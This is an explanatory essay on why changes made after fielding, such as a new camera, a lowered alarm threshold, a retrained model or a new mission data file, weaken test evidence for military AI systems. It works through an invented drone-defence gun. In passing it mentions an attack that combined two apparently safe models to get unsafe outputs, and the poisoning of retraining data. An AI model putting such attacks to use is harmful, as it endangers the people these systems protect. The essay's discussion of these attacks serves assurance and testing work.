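# How changes made by integrators and maintainers after fielding affect the validity of military AI testing

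## What testing establishes and who changes the system afterwards

Armed forces test weapons and other equipment before giving them to units. This work, called test and evaluation, involves collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria. Officials deciding whether to buy a system in quantity or send it to the field use the results as evidence of how it will behave in the field. Military systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI) go through the same process with some additions. Like other equipment, they also change in service. Engineers connect them to new sensors and networks, technicians repair and recalibrate them, and programmers update their software. After such changes, the old results may support claims about the system now in use fully, partly or hardly at all. The validity of the test evidence is this degree of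 support.

### Testing and the decision to field

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes three kinds of test that the Pentagon runs on its weapons. Contractors and government staff run developmental tests before initial production or deployment to get feedback on the system's design and combat capability. Government testers run operational tests before full-rate production or deployment to judge whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Live-fire tests assess how well a system survives attack and how much damage its own weapons do.

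Engineers use developmental testing to answer technical questions, such as whether a radar detects an object the size of a small drone at three kilometres, or whether the software loses track when two objects cross. They choose the conditions and can repeat a run until they understand a failure.

In operational testing, the people who will use the equipment operate it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires the initial operational test to use production or fielding equipment, or representative articles. Trained operators run the equipment in realistic combat conditions, together with the other systems it needs to do its job. Hardware test articles carry the software versions intended for production and come with draft maintenance manuals. The developer's employees may take part only to the extent that they will also operate, maintain or support the system on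 real missions. This restriction makes sense because an ordinary unit cannot repeat results that depended on an expert keeping the equipment working.

Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, so it covers soldiers and machine together. Operational suitability is the degree to which the system can be put into field use and kept there satisfactorily, which includes reliability, maintainability, training, documentation and the design of the controls.

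When a system contains AI, testers add a stage in which they test the AI model on its own before testing it inside the complete system. The model is the component that turns inputs such as images into outputs such as labels. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) compares this to testing an aircraft's flight controls first as a subsystem and then in flight as part of the whole aircraft. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, divides the data into four sets. Developers fit the model to a training set, tune it on a validation set, and check the finished model on a test set that they share with the testers. The testers keep a fourth, independent test set to themselves. It shares no examples with the other three and includes kinds of example absent from the training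 data, so a model cannot do well on it merely by memorising answers.

Fielding means handing the system to military units for real use. In major US hardware programmes, the official in charge of the acquisition decides on full-rate production after the initial operational test. For software, the corresponding decision is whether to field and deploy in full. Commanders sometimes cannot wait that long, so the Department of Defense also allows early fielding based on an operational assessment, which may use a pre-production system and supports the decision only for a particular theatre and use. Autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and engage targets without further action by an operator, go through an additional review, and the Department of Defense guidebook lists three senior officials who must approve them before fielding. In every case the deciding official accepts a risk that testing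 has measured only in part, because the trials covered only some of the possible conditions.

Independent scrutiny of operational testing has shrunk. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees this testing across the US armed forces. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons according to GAO. GAO also reported in March 2026 that the department planned to revise its weapon test policies by the end of the year.

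### The parts of a military AI system

In an invented example, an air base defends itself against small drones with a gun that classifies aircraft by camera and radar and recommends whether to fire. The gun is not based on any real weapon, and all figures about it are also invented.

Its radar measures where an object is and how fast it moves, and its camera takes pictures of the object. From these data the model produces a score for each class it knows, such as hostile drone, friendly aircraft or bird. The model learned to do this through machine learning, instead of following rules that someone wrote. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes machine learning as a technique in which developers let a model work out a procedure from a large number of examples and correct it where its output is wrong.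 A vision model may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and engineers generally cannot tell what any one of them means by looking at it.

The model runs inside ordinary software that crops and rescales each picture before the model receives it, matches the picture to the right radar track, and compares the model's score for "hostile drone" with an alarm threshold. When the score passes the threshold, the display shows a recommendation to fire. A lower threshold therefore produces more recommendations, some based on weaker evidence. The gun fires only if the operator watching the display approves.

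The Department of Defense calls this arrangement "human in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the operator watches and steps in only when something looks wrong, and with a human "out of the loop", the system acts without oversight. A system can switch between these arrangements during a mission, in which case testers also have to examine the transitions.

Real systems often contain several AI components. The guidebook's example is a driverless vehicle with a learned vision component, a route planner that may follow hand-written rules, and a third component that combines their outputs into steering and braking. A system's configuration is its exact combination of hardware, software, models, settings and connections at a given time. Its tested baseline is the last configuration that went through full testing.

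### Integrators and maintainers

Integrators and maintainers both move a system away from its tested baseline through their ordinary work. Integrators connect an AI component to sensors, weapons, data, software and other systems. For the gun, an integrator might write the software that brings in tracks from a neighbouring unit's radar, link the display to the base's command network, or mount the whole assembly on a truck instead of a tower. Maintainers keep a fielded system working. They replace a cracked camera, realign the camera and barrel so that both point at the same spot, install a security patch, or retune a setting when false alarms are tiring the crew.

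Government engineering centres do some integration, but contractors do most of it because the companies that built the components tend to hold the source code and interface specifications. For much the same reason, a model's developer usually does any retraining. Uniformed technicians in the unit inspect equipment, swap parts and load approved software. Heavier repairs go to depots, where contractors and government employees, many of them civilians, overhaul and rebuild equipment. The U.S. Code classifies some software maintenance as depot work, and it bars a military department from spending more than half of its yearly depot maintenance money on contractors.

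In practice, how work is divided between soldiers and contractors also depends on who holds the technical data. GAO reported in September 2025 that the government and contractors had disputed which data the military needs for maintenance, and that the resulting gaps can hinder the military's own repairs. Task & Purpose, a US military news site, reports that the Navy pays millions of dollars to fly contractors out to ships for repairs that the sailors aboard could make. Campaigners for a military "right to repair" want service members to do more of this work. According to POGO, an advocacy group that supports them, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in April 2025 directing the Army to propose contract changes where intellectual property limits its access to maintenance tools, software and technical data.

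A corporal with a manual or a company engineer with the source code may change a setting on a fielded system, and neither has necessarily read the test report. If the right-to-repair campaign succeeds, military maintainers will make more of these changes. That could make repairs much faster, but it would also spread the knowledge of what has changed across many more people.

### People as part of the tested system

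Test reports on AI tend to concentrate on the algorithm. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) object to this in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, their summary of a session at a conference on responsible military AI in Seoul. David Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that "system" should cover the algorithm, the platform and "the humans whose actions affect performance". An operator may catch the machine's errors or overrule it when it is right, so the algorithm's accuracy alone does not predict results in the field.

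The session summary compares two hypothetical AI components. One that is right 95 percent of the time, but whose operators struggle to make up for its mistakes, may do worse than one that is right 90 percent of the time and works well with its operators. If operators catch one in ten of the first component's errors, human and machine together are right in 95.5 percent of cases. If operators catch seven in ten of the second component's errors, the total is 97 percent. These catch rates are only illustrations, and the calculation leaves out cases in which an operator overrules a correct output.

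Real figures for how often people catch machine errors are hard to obtain. Helmer notes that many programmes assume a human will correct these errors, and that testers do not currently check this assumption effectively. Part of the difficulty is that an AI component needs a very large number of test cases, while a trial with human users can recruit some tens of participants at best. He also concedes that militaries have long had much of this problem with equipment that contains no AI.

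The discussion in Seoul centred on operators, but its reasoning also applies to the people who configure and repair a system, because their actions affect performance too. A technician can change the gun's performance by mounting its camera two degrees off, and an engineer can do so by changing the alarm threshold. An operator's slip spoils one engagement, whereas a misaligned camera can spoil every engagement until somebody notices. Testers can also run a trial with a range of operators to see how much the results vary between them, but they cannot sample the repairs and changes that people will make two years later.

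US test documents partly adopt this wider view. The Department of Defense lists maintainers, engineers and programmers, along with operators, among the people who must be able to understand an autonomous system to do their jobs. *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020) also lists maintainers and system administrators among those whom operational cybersecurity testing may include, although the 2024 instruction has since replaced its provisions on operational testing. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers of AI-enabled systems must evaluate the instructions and resources that users receive for both maintenance and operation. These provisions focus on whether people can understand the system, keep it running and defend it, which is a different question from whether two competent technicians with the same manual would leave the gun equally good at recognising a friendly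 aircraft. Testers can answer the second question only if maintenance is part of the trial.

Michael Boardman, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, believes testing has to be repeated whenever the context of use or the operational environment changes, if necessary quickly and in theatre. He is describing changes around the system, but a change to the system itself, such as a new camera or a retrained model, seems at least as good a reason to retest.

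### Three hundred trials and three changes

Suppose that trained soldiers operated the invented gun, with its production software, in 300 operational test trials. In each trial a friendly aircraft flew within range, and the gun never recommended firing on it. The responsible official fielded the gun partly because of that record.

A year later, the configuration has changed. The camera failed, and a technician from the unit fitted a newer type because the manufacturer no longer makes the old one. The system was missing drones, so a contractor's field engineer lowered the alarm threshold. The contractor then retrained the model on pictures of drones that the enemy had begun to use and sent the new version to the base as a software update.

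Everyone involved had a sound reason and did the job competently. The gun may now be better at stopping drones than it was on the test range. It may also be more likely to recommend firing on a friendly helicopter, but nobody has flown one past it since the changes. Whether the changes made the gun worse is a separate question from whether anyone still has evidence about how it behaves. The 300 results come from trials with a different camera, threshold and model, so it is unclear what they still show about the gun now at the base.

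## Why a test result holds only for the configuration tested

The 300 trials of the hypothetical gun are evidence about the gun now at the base only if there is reason to think that it behaves like the gun tested on the range. Engineers often set out such reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument linking claims about a system to the evidence for them. The Department of Defense lists assurance cases among its recommended practices for testing autonomous systems.

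### Claims, evidence and argument

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into three parts. The claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable for its intended use. The evidence consists of testers' observations of the system that are relevant to those claims. The argument explains why observations made under particular conditions support a claim about the system in the field.

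One claim about the gun might be that it does not recommend firing on friendly aircraft, with the 300 trials as evidence. Anyone making this claim has to explain why the aircraft and weather on the range resemble those around the base, and why the gun at the base is still the same, in the respects that matter, as the one soldiers operated on the range.

Claims without evidence give people unfounded confidence, and evidence that isn't tied to a claim doesn't inform any decision. Richard and colleagues worry most about a third failure, in which the claims and the evidence are both in order, so the paperwork looks complete, but nobody has examined the connection between them. The gun's file is in this state a year after fielding. The claim is unchanged and everything in the test report is still true, but three adjustments (deliberate changes to a fielded system by an integrator or maintainer)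 have weakened the link between the claim and the report.

Richard and colleagues write about agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources of information. They exclude classical machine learning, which would include the gun's image classifier. Their three-part structure still applies to the gun because it applies to evidence of any kind. Their findings about weaknesses specific to agents apply less well. Those findings rest mostly on reasoning from how agents and test methods work, without experiments.

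### The argument in five steps

The case for doubting old results after an adjustment runs as follows:

1. Test evidence comes from a particular article under particular conditions.
2. It supports a claim about the fielded system only to the extent that the two match in the respects that affect behaviour.
3. Adjustments alter some of the respects in which the two used to match.
4. For a learned model, nobody can reliably say in advance which respects affect behaviour.
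5. An adjustment therefore weakens the inference from the test results to the fielded system until someone shows otherwise.

Few dispute that test evidence comes from a particular article under particular conditions. Richard and colleagues add that testers also sample particular points and use particular measures. In the gun's trials, the measure was whether a recommendation to fire appeared on the display. A model that scored every friendly aircraft just below the alarm threshold would have produced the same 300 clean results as a model that scored them all near zero. The difference becomes important once a field engineer lowers the threshold, because the first model could then recommend firing on friendly aircraft.

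How closely the tested and fielded systems must match is more controversial. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, assessors may count a record of past operation as evidence only if it concerns an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, grant that this rule could reasonably be called Draconian. They accept that after a change the earlier runs are no longer samples from the process the assessor wants to predict, so the usual statistical calculation no longer applies. The runs are still relevant, though somewhat less so. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability, but in their view this is rare, and the difficulty is working out how much less relevant the old runs are.

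It is more sensible to say that a difference between the tested and fielded configurations weakens the inference from a test result than that it voids the inference. If the match had to be perfect, no fielded weapon would have any test evidence, because the gun at the base and the gun tested on the range have small manufacturing differences. Whether small changes are as rarely harmful in learned models as in other engineered systems is a separate question that depends on how well engineers understand those models.

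### Extrapolating from test points

A sceptic might reply that assessors always extrapolate from tests, and that a new camera is no reason to stop. No helicopter will repeat one of the 300 passes exactly, so assessors were already going beyond their data when the gun entered service.

*Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) explains when such extrapolation works, using a car tyre as an example. Nobody can test a tyre on every combination of road surface, water, temperature and curve. But engineers know from physics which of these factors matter and how performance varies with them, so they can test a modest number of well-chosen combinations and infer the rest statistically. The method depends on four conditions: engineers must know which factors are important, there must not be too many of them, performance must change smoothly between the test points, and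 engineers must know in advance where it is likely to change abruptly.

Tate and Sparrow, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation serving the Pentagon, conclude that autonomous systems will generally not meet all four. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Department of Defense's developmental testing office, gives much the same reason. Testers can interpolate between test points, or extrapolate beyond them, only if they can describe the system's performance envelope. Machine learning has no underlying theory that would let them do this with confidence, and small variations in input often cause chaotic changes in output.

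The sceptic is therefore right that extrapolation is unavoidable, but its quality depends on what engineers understand about the system. At fielding, the assessors had to extrapolate from 300 passes to the other passes the same gun would face. After the three adjustments, they also have to extrapolate from that gun to the altered gun, and the original trials don't help with this because the camera, model and threshold stayed the same throughout. The sceptic's objection also applies to the original evidence, which was weaker than 300 clean results suggest even before any maintainer changed the gun.

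### What engineers can trace

For much conventional software, engineers can predict what a change will affect by checking which routines call which others and following the data between them. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* proposes a reliability measure that relies on this. Upgrading a component affects the execution paths that run through it but may not affect others, so testers do not have to measure the unaffected paths again. Suppose a contractor rewrites the part of the gun's software that draws the map on the operator's display. If no other routine uses the map, the old tests of the radar tracker are as valid as they were before.

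Tracing has limits in conventional software too. Tate and Sparrow note that it becomes impractical when the code is complex enough. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* warns that a single software update could set off cascading failures in tightly coupled military networks. Two programs sharing a processor can also slow each other down without exchanging any data. An engineer's claim that a change is harmless is therefore only as reliable as the tracing behind it.

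The same exercise yields very little with a learned model. An engineer can follow every step of the calculation, but as Tate and Sparrow point out, the steps are a large number of weighted sums, none of which corresponds to a rule that a person could check. They describe the output as a "hunch". A typical image classifier also passes every picture through the same parameters, and retraining can shift any of them. After the contractor retrains the model to recognize new drones, it may therefore score helicopters differently, even if nobody added or removed any helicopter pictures.

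Software engineers have a slogan for this, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) explains that a model is sensitive to the data and to training choices, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which sets how much each correction changes the model.

The slogan is too strong when applied to a whole weapon. Replacing a worn seat in the operator's cabin, for example, could not plausibly affect the image classifier. Engineers can often establish from drawings and code that a change does not affect the model, its inputs or the software that acts on its outputs, in which case the earlier evidence about the model's behaviour remains valid. The premise that nobody knows what matters applies to changes that do affect them. A new camera may differ from the old one in colour balance, sharpness and noise. An engineer can list these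 differences from the data sheets, but cannot tell from the list which of these properties the model relies on to distinguish a helicopter from a drone.

Models have improved enormously since Tate and Sparrow wrote in 2018, but researchers' understanding of their inner workings has not kept up. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues reported that developers still cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of the most advanced systems, and that they evaluate these systems mainly by watching how they respond to selected inputs.

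This does not imply that changes to a model or its inputs usually do harm. The gun's model may work well with the new camera, but someone has to run pictures from that camera through it to find out.

### Evidence that expires in an unchanged system

Armed forces commonly handle the problem by assuming that test evidence remains valid for the fielded system until a declared change to the configuration triggers revalidation. Richard and colleagues call this assumption evidence currency. It is one of eight they identified behind 240 test practices extracted from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones. Organisations try to make it true by freezing the deployed model, controlling versions and revalidating after defined changes. They also tend to tie regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to see whether anything has stopped working, to declared software releases.

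Anyone can check a version number, but behaviour can change without anyone declaring it. The gun's retrained model arrived as a software update with a new version number, which should prompt somebody to ask about testing. The new camera may appear in the maintenance log as an ordinary repair. The lower threshold may not appear anywhere if the field engineer regarded it as routine tuning. The configuration record would then show only one of the gun's three changes.

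Test evidence can also stop being valid when nobody has changed the system. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical naval system that maintains a current picture of surrounding ships across changes of watch. It passes on its own earlier inferences together with observations, without marking which is which, and the stored inferences influence what it does next. The software and its version number stay the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the stored data would preserve the tested configuration, but the system could then no longer keep its picture current, which is the function the navy wanted.

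The gun's classifier has no such memory, but the gun still ages. Recoil gradually knocks the camera out of line, and salt clouds the lens. The resulting unintended change in performance is called drift. Drift can also come from accumulated data or new conditions, such as an enemy switching to a different drone.

Much of maintainers' work protects the test evidence, so they could fairly object that the five-step argument makes them look like a threat to it. A technician who cleans the lens and realigns the camera to its original tolerance brings the gun closer to the condition in which it was tested. Without that work, the test results would apply less well to the gun.

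A test result becomes weaker evidence about a fielded gun as the gun departs from its tested baseline, and an adjustment can reduce that difference as well as increase it. To show that a repair has restored the gun, a technician needs a record of its tested condition and a measurement taken after the repair. If testers never recorded how precisely they had aligned the camera, a technician can do the repair well and still not know whether the gun is back in its tested condition.

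Restoring the tested configuration also doesn't help when operating conditions have changed. If the enemy adopts a new drone, the old results become a poorer guide to how many drones the gun will stop, even if the gun is configured exactly as it was in testing. The contractor's retraining addressed that problem, but it also cast doubt on the evidence about friendly aircraft, which had remained reliable until then. Some of the old evidence would have become less reliable whether or not the contractor retrained the model.

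### Better performance and weaker evidence

A test result holds only for the configuration tested, so a modified weapon needs fresh evidence even if it was good enough before the change. This can seem unreasonable, because most people who adjust a weapon are trying to improve it, and they often succeed.

Some intended improvements make a system worse. Salako and colleagues observe that bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs and occasionally reduce reliability overall. They suggest that an assessor's confidence in a fix should depend on how often similar fixes, in systems of similar complexity, have made things worse. For learned components, *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* describes "correction cascades", in which a small improvement to one model worsens the performance of the system that uses its output. On the gun, this could happen if engineers had chosen the alarm threshold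 to suit a model that gave low scores. A retrained model might rank objects more accurately but give every object a higher score, so that some helicopters would cross a threshold they used to fall below. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, adds that entangled signals make it hard to isolate an improvement in such systems.

An old system's test results can mislead even when its replacement is a real improvement. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider an assessor who is certain that a new system is at least as reliable as the one it replaces. They prove that starting from the old system's reliability estimate and updating it with test results from the new one can give an over-optimistic answer, even though this method seems cautious.

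A deliberately crude example shows why. Suppose analysts know only that another gun's old software is either terrible or superb, with even odds. Terrible software recommends firing on half of all friendly aircraft, and superb software on one in a million. A contractor then replaces the old software with a version that is certainly no worse. If the old software was terrible, the new version might be mediocre, with one wrong recommendation in a thousand. If the old software was superb, the new version is superb too.

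Testers run 300 trials of the new version without a wrong recommendation. Mediocre software gets through that many trials without an error about 74 percent of the time, so there is still a roughly 43 percent chance that the new version is mediocre. Analysts who still assumed that the software must be either terrible or superb would feel sure it is superb, because terrible software would be very unlikely to get through 300 trials without an error. The contractor's improvement made the fault rare enough that testing can easily miss it, whereas testing would have exposed it before.

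Degraded performance can therefore occur without lost evidence, and vice versa. A gun whose ageing radar has lost a third of its range is worse than it was at fielding, but if the crew measured the loss last week, they can plan around it. The retrained gun may be a better weapon with an unknown error rate. A commander might still have good reasons to use it, but the 300 trials would be a poor one.

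### Losing one part of a claim

How much retesting an adjustment requires also depends on how the assurance case is divided. The claim that "the gun works" contains several narrower claims that rely on different tests, including that the radar detects a small drone at three kilometres, that shots land where the system aims, that the gun does not recommend firing on friendly aircraft, and that the crew notices when a recommendation is wrong. Retraining the model does not affect the evidence about the radar or where shots land, but the claims about friendly aircraft and the crew lose support because both depend on what the model outputs.

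Lowering the threshold does not by itself change the model's scores. If it had been the only adjustment, and if testers had saved the scores from the 300 trials, an analyst could have compared each score with the new threshold in an afternoon and recovered most of the evidence about false recommendations. This check would have provided less evidence about the crew, who now see more alarms than they did on the range and may pay less attention to each. But the camera and the model changed as well, so any saved scores no longer match those the gun would produce.

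Richard and colleagues favour narrow claims for similar reasons, although they write about agentic systems. They find that published test practice does not support broad claims about the behaviour of such a system as a whole. It can support narrower claims, such as one about a limited role in a stated context, provided that the test methods mature and the assurance case states the remaining uncertainty. If the claims about the gun are narrow, a camera swap puts only some of them in doubt, so testers know where to spend their time.

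This has limits, because the claim that matters most to a helicopter pilot, that the gun and its crew will not shoot at friendly aircraft, depends on all the parts together. If that claim proves false, the cause may be hard to find. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a system that sometimes fails to warn its human teammates of a certain threat. The sensors may not detect the threat, or the software may misidentify it, classify it as unimportant or withhold the warning, and several of these faults may occur at once.

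Good results for each part also do not guarantee a good result for the whole. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two AI models that each seemed safe. Each model complied with less than 3 percent of harmful requests on its own, but the attacker obtained unsafe outputs from the combination 43 percent of the time. They caution that the set-up was deliberately hostile and was not a military system. The gun's camera and retrained model were also checked separately, though no attacker will be involved when they are combined in the workshop. The camera meets its manufacturer's specification, and the model may have done well on the contractor's test pictures, which probably came from a different camera.

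## What counts as an adjustment

The new camera, the lower threshold and the retrained model on the hypothetical gun all count as adjustments because an integrator or maintainer made each change deliberately. An adjustment can be to hardware, software, settings, data or the model, and it counts regardless of its size, how it was documented or whether it affects performance. A technician who turns one screw to realign the camera has made an adjustment, even if the gun ends up exactly as the testers left it. The effects of an adjustment need not be deliberate. If the technician mounts the new camera two degrees off by mistake, fitting it is still an adjustment, and the misalignment is one of its effects.

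Integrator and maintainer are roles that an operator can also fill. An operator who zooms the camera during an engagement is using the gun. If the same operator opens a menu and saves a lower alarm threshold, the next crew inherits it, so the operator has done a maintainer's work. Whether a change outlasts the shift is a rough test, but it works in most cases.

### Adjustments and modifications

The existing military term for a change to equipment in service, "modification", is narrower than "adjustment". The U.S. Air Force's *AF/A5/7 Capability Development Guidebook, Volume 2H* defines a modification as a change to hardware or software that serves an operational mission requirement. It adds or removes a capability, improves technical performance or suitability, or changes the form, fit, function and interface of the equipment.

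Replacing a worn part with an identical one is an adjustment but not a modification. Lowering the gun's threshold is a borderline case. The field engineer did it to improve performance, so read literally, the definition of a modification might cover it, but probably nobody would file a proposal for a change that takes ten seconds at a menu. An office that asks about testing only when somebody proposes a modification will therefore miss many adjustments.

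### Five kinds of adjustment

Who makes an adjustment and what trace it leaves depend largely on what it changes. The table shows the usual pattern for US equipment. Its frequencies are rough estimates, except where the text below gives figures.

| What changes | Who usually changes it | How often | Record | Normally a modification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical parts and calibration | Unit technicians, or depots for heavy repairs | When something breaks or an inspection falls due | Maintenance log | No, unless the new part has a different design |
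| Settings and reference data | Field engineers and crews for settings, specialist centres for reference data | Settings at any time, reference data from yearly to within days | Patchy for settings, good for reference data | Usually not |
| The model | Its developer | Irregularly, as new data or complaints build up | Version number | Probably, though practice may vary |
| Connections to other systems | Integrators, mostly contractors | Occasionally | Interface documents | Yes for a new link, no for a change at the far end |
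| Surrounding software | Contractors and government software centres | Months or years between large releases, with smaller patches in between | Version number and release notes | Usually for new functions, less clearly for small patches |

The Department of the Air Force (2024) requires military and civilian staff who maintain its fielded systems to follow its official manuals, called technical orders. A log may show that a technician followed the order when replacing a part, but not how the equipment performed afterwards. Technicians also replace parts that still work. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a report on fiscal year 2024 from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), notes that some components removed from the F-35 fighter pass their tests at the repair site. Poor training, wrong diagnostics and maintainers' errors all contribute to these unnecessary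 removals. On the gun, a needless replacement could leave the model working with a different camera.

Retraining a model would count as a modification under the Air Force definition if it improved technical performance. But a model's parameters are a file of numbers, so a unit could load new ones much as it loads new reference data. Giving them less scrutiny as a result would be a mistake, because an engineer can tell what a line of reference data does by reading it, which isn't possible with a single parameter.

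A new link to another system clearly fits the definition because it changes an interface. Changes at the far end of an existing link are harder to notice. If the neighbouring unit upgrades the radar that sends tracks to the gun, the gun receives different data although nobody has touched it. The neighbouring unit may document the upgrade well, but in its own files. For testing purposes, it makes sense to count whatever feeds the model as part of the system, and so to treat the radar upgrade as an adjustment to the gun too.

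Large releases of surrounding software can be far apart. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers fiscal year 2025, one version of the aircraft's software reached units in September 2021 and the next in May 2022. The version after that was due in March 2023 but had not arrived by the end of September 2025. Its developers had planned three iterations and needed at least 13. However, the F-35 force as a whole receives software more often than it did during the aircraft's original development. In its earlier report, DOT&E warned that the pace was straining cybersecurity test teams and that some capabilities would reach units without full cybersecurity testing.

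### Mission data files

Combat aircraft carry files of known radar signatures, which are an unusually well-documented kind of reference data. An aircraft picks up a radar signal, measures features such as its frequency and pulse timing, and looks for a match in the file. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* (2024), these mission data files help the F-35 tell friend from foe and give its electronic warfare equipment the latest information on enemy methods.

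The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) describes how a file changes. Analysts search intelligence data for new or altered signals, and engineers work out how these would affect each aircraft's equipment. They may conclude that crews need only change their tactics. Otherwise a reprogramming centre writes a new file and tests it in the laboratory, on real hardware, in a computer simulation or by analysis. Flight tests follow only if required. In an emergency, the centre aims to release the change within 24 hours of confirming the need for it, and may send out the file before checking that it works with units' loading equipment. A commander decides which software to load, and the unit reports back within 72 hours of finishing.

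This is a careful procedure, with a test before release and a record after loading. But under the same manual, a change to mission data alone does not count as a modification of the aircraft, so nobody has to submit a modification proposal. This rule may be meant to spare urgent updates the paperwork that goes with new hardware. As a result, the signals an aircraft recognises can change while its official modification history stays the same.

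Updates have also become more frequent. Colonel Larry Fenner, who commanded the Air Force wing responsible for this work, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service used to reprogram files perhaps once or twice a year. In September 2025, he told Breaking Defense that the wing's support for operations was "nonstop". A new F-35 file normally takes three months to produce. A joint Navy and Air Force team with civilian contractors finished one in six weeks for a Marine squadron that had deployed early, according to Naval Aviation News' *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2025). That file contained more than 100 intelligence updates and design features, so a single update can be a large change.

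### Drift, learning, unexpected use and tampering

A fielded system can also come to differ from the tested one without an adjustment, most commonly through drift. An F-35 is hard to detect partly because it reflects little radar energy, a property that can deteriorate with age. DOT&E wants the services to measure this property in flight to track the aircraft's long-term condition, but by the end of fiscal year 2025, none had done so since initial operational testing finished in September 2023. The original results may still hold, but they are getting older even for unaltered aircraft.

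The gun's retrained model arrived as a finished update, which is an adjustment. Other systems can learn in service by updating their own parameters. Suppose the gun changed its parameters after every engagement, according to whether the operator approved or rejected its recommendation. An engineer would have switched that feature on deliberately, but no one would have chosen or examined the individual changes. Two guns that left the factory with the same model would soon behave differently. Accumulated memory, which belongs with drift, is slightly different because the parameters stay fixed while stored data change what the model receives.

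Operators may also use an unchanged system for something that testers never examined. If crews at the base start using the gun's camera to watch for people at the fence, the gun still has its tested configuration, but the 300 trials with aircraft provide no evidence about how well it spots people. A U.S. Air Force airworthiness bulletin cites a requirement to assess changes in how crews use an aircraft as well as changes to its design.

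Enemy tampering is deliberate, but it does not count as an adjustment because it is not done by an integrator or maintainer acting for the force that owns the system. An enemy may still exploit an adjustment. If an adversary plants misleading pictures in the collection a contractor uses for retraining, the retraining is an adjustment, and the contractor unknowingly delivers the tampering with it. Reprogramming laboratories are an obvious target for the same reason. In fiscal year 2024, according to DOT&E, testers began attacking the laboratory that supplies F-35 mission data to look for weaknesses.

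These distinctions matter because someone makes an adjustment at a specific time, so an armed force can require that person or organisation to declare it and can make the declaration trigger a test. Drift and accumulated memory may alter behaviour gradually with no declared change, as in the naval system that Richard and colleagues imagined, so testers have to measure behaviour on a schedule or monitor the system in use. A system that learns in service may log the date of each change, but nobody has judged whether the change was a good idea. Crews know when they start using equipment in a new way, but they may not think of it as a change worth reporting. Someone who tampers with a system also makes a change at a specific time, but hides the date and their identity.

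The author and date of an adjustment are of little use unless someone records them. The undeclared threshold change would look the same as drift in the gun's records.

### Hard cases

Strictly speaking, any adjustment means the system is no longer in the configuration that was tested, unless the adjustment restores that configuration. For deciding what to retest, it is more useful to ask which claims about the system the existing tests still support.

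Suppose a field engineer moves the gun's threshold within the range that was tested. If testers ran the trials at both the old and new values, the gun is still in a tested configuration. If the new value lies between two tested values, the exact configuration is untested, but the results carry over unusually well. With the camera and model unchanged, raising the threshold can only remove recommendations and lowering it can only add them. If 2 of 1,000 recorded pictures of friendly aircraft score above 0.7 and 9 score above 0.6, then between 2 and 9 of them must score above 0.65. Few other settings have such a predictable effect. The argument also fails if "the range" means only what the menu allows, or if soldiers operated the gun at only one value, because then nobody has seen how a crew copes with more alarms.

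Whether a camera from another supplier is a like-for-like replacement depends on which features have to match. The U.S. Coast Guard's definitions for configuration management are largely physical. Form covers features such as weight, shape and size, and fit is the ability to connect with other items. Two cameras can match in all these respects, and even in resolution, yet produce pictures with different colours or noise. The system then still counts as the tested configuration for claims about the radar and, if the technician has aligned the camera properly, for claims about where shots land, but not for claims about recognising aircraft. A spare of the original type is much less of a problem, because testers always accepted some variation between individual cameras. Even then, a manufacturer may change the sensor inside without changing the part number.

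A routine update to a combat aircraft's mission data does not change its hardware or main software, so earlier test results still apply to flying and dropping bombs, but not to which radars the aircraft recognises. A new entry can also affect how the aircraft identifies radars already listed. If a newly listed hostile radar closely resembles a civilian one, the aircraft may begin to confuse two signals it used to tell apart.

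Aircrews could reasonably object to treating each new file as a new aircraft, because these aircraft are built to take new files and testers can gather evidence about the process that produces the files as well as about any single file. If a laboratory has produced a long run of files with few errors, that is some reason to trust the next one, provided the laboratory makes and checks it in the same way. A laboratory in a hurry may not do so. Aronson, in *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, describes a faster procedure that an Air Force squadron has tried in exercises, with a risk matrix to help it tell commanders how much risk they are accepting. The quality of the checks also matters, and an older DOT&E report found that the US laboratory lacked adequate equipment to test files fully under realistic, stressing conditions.

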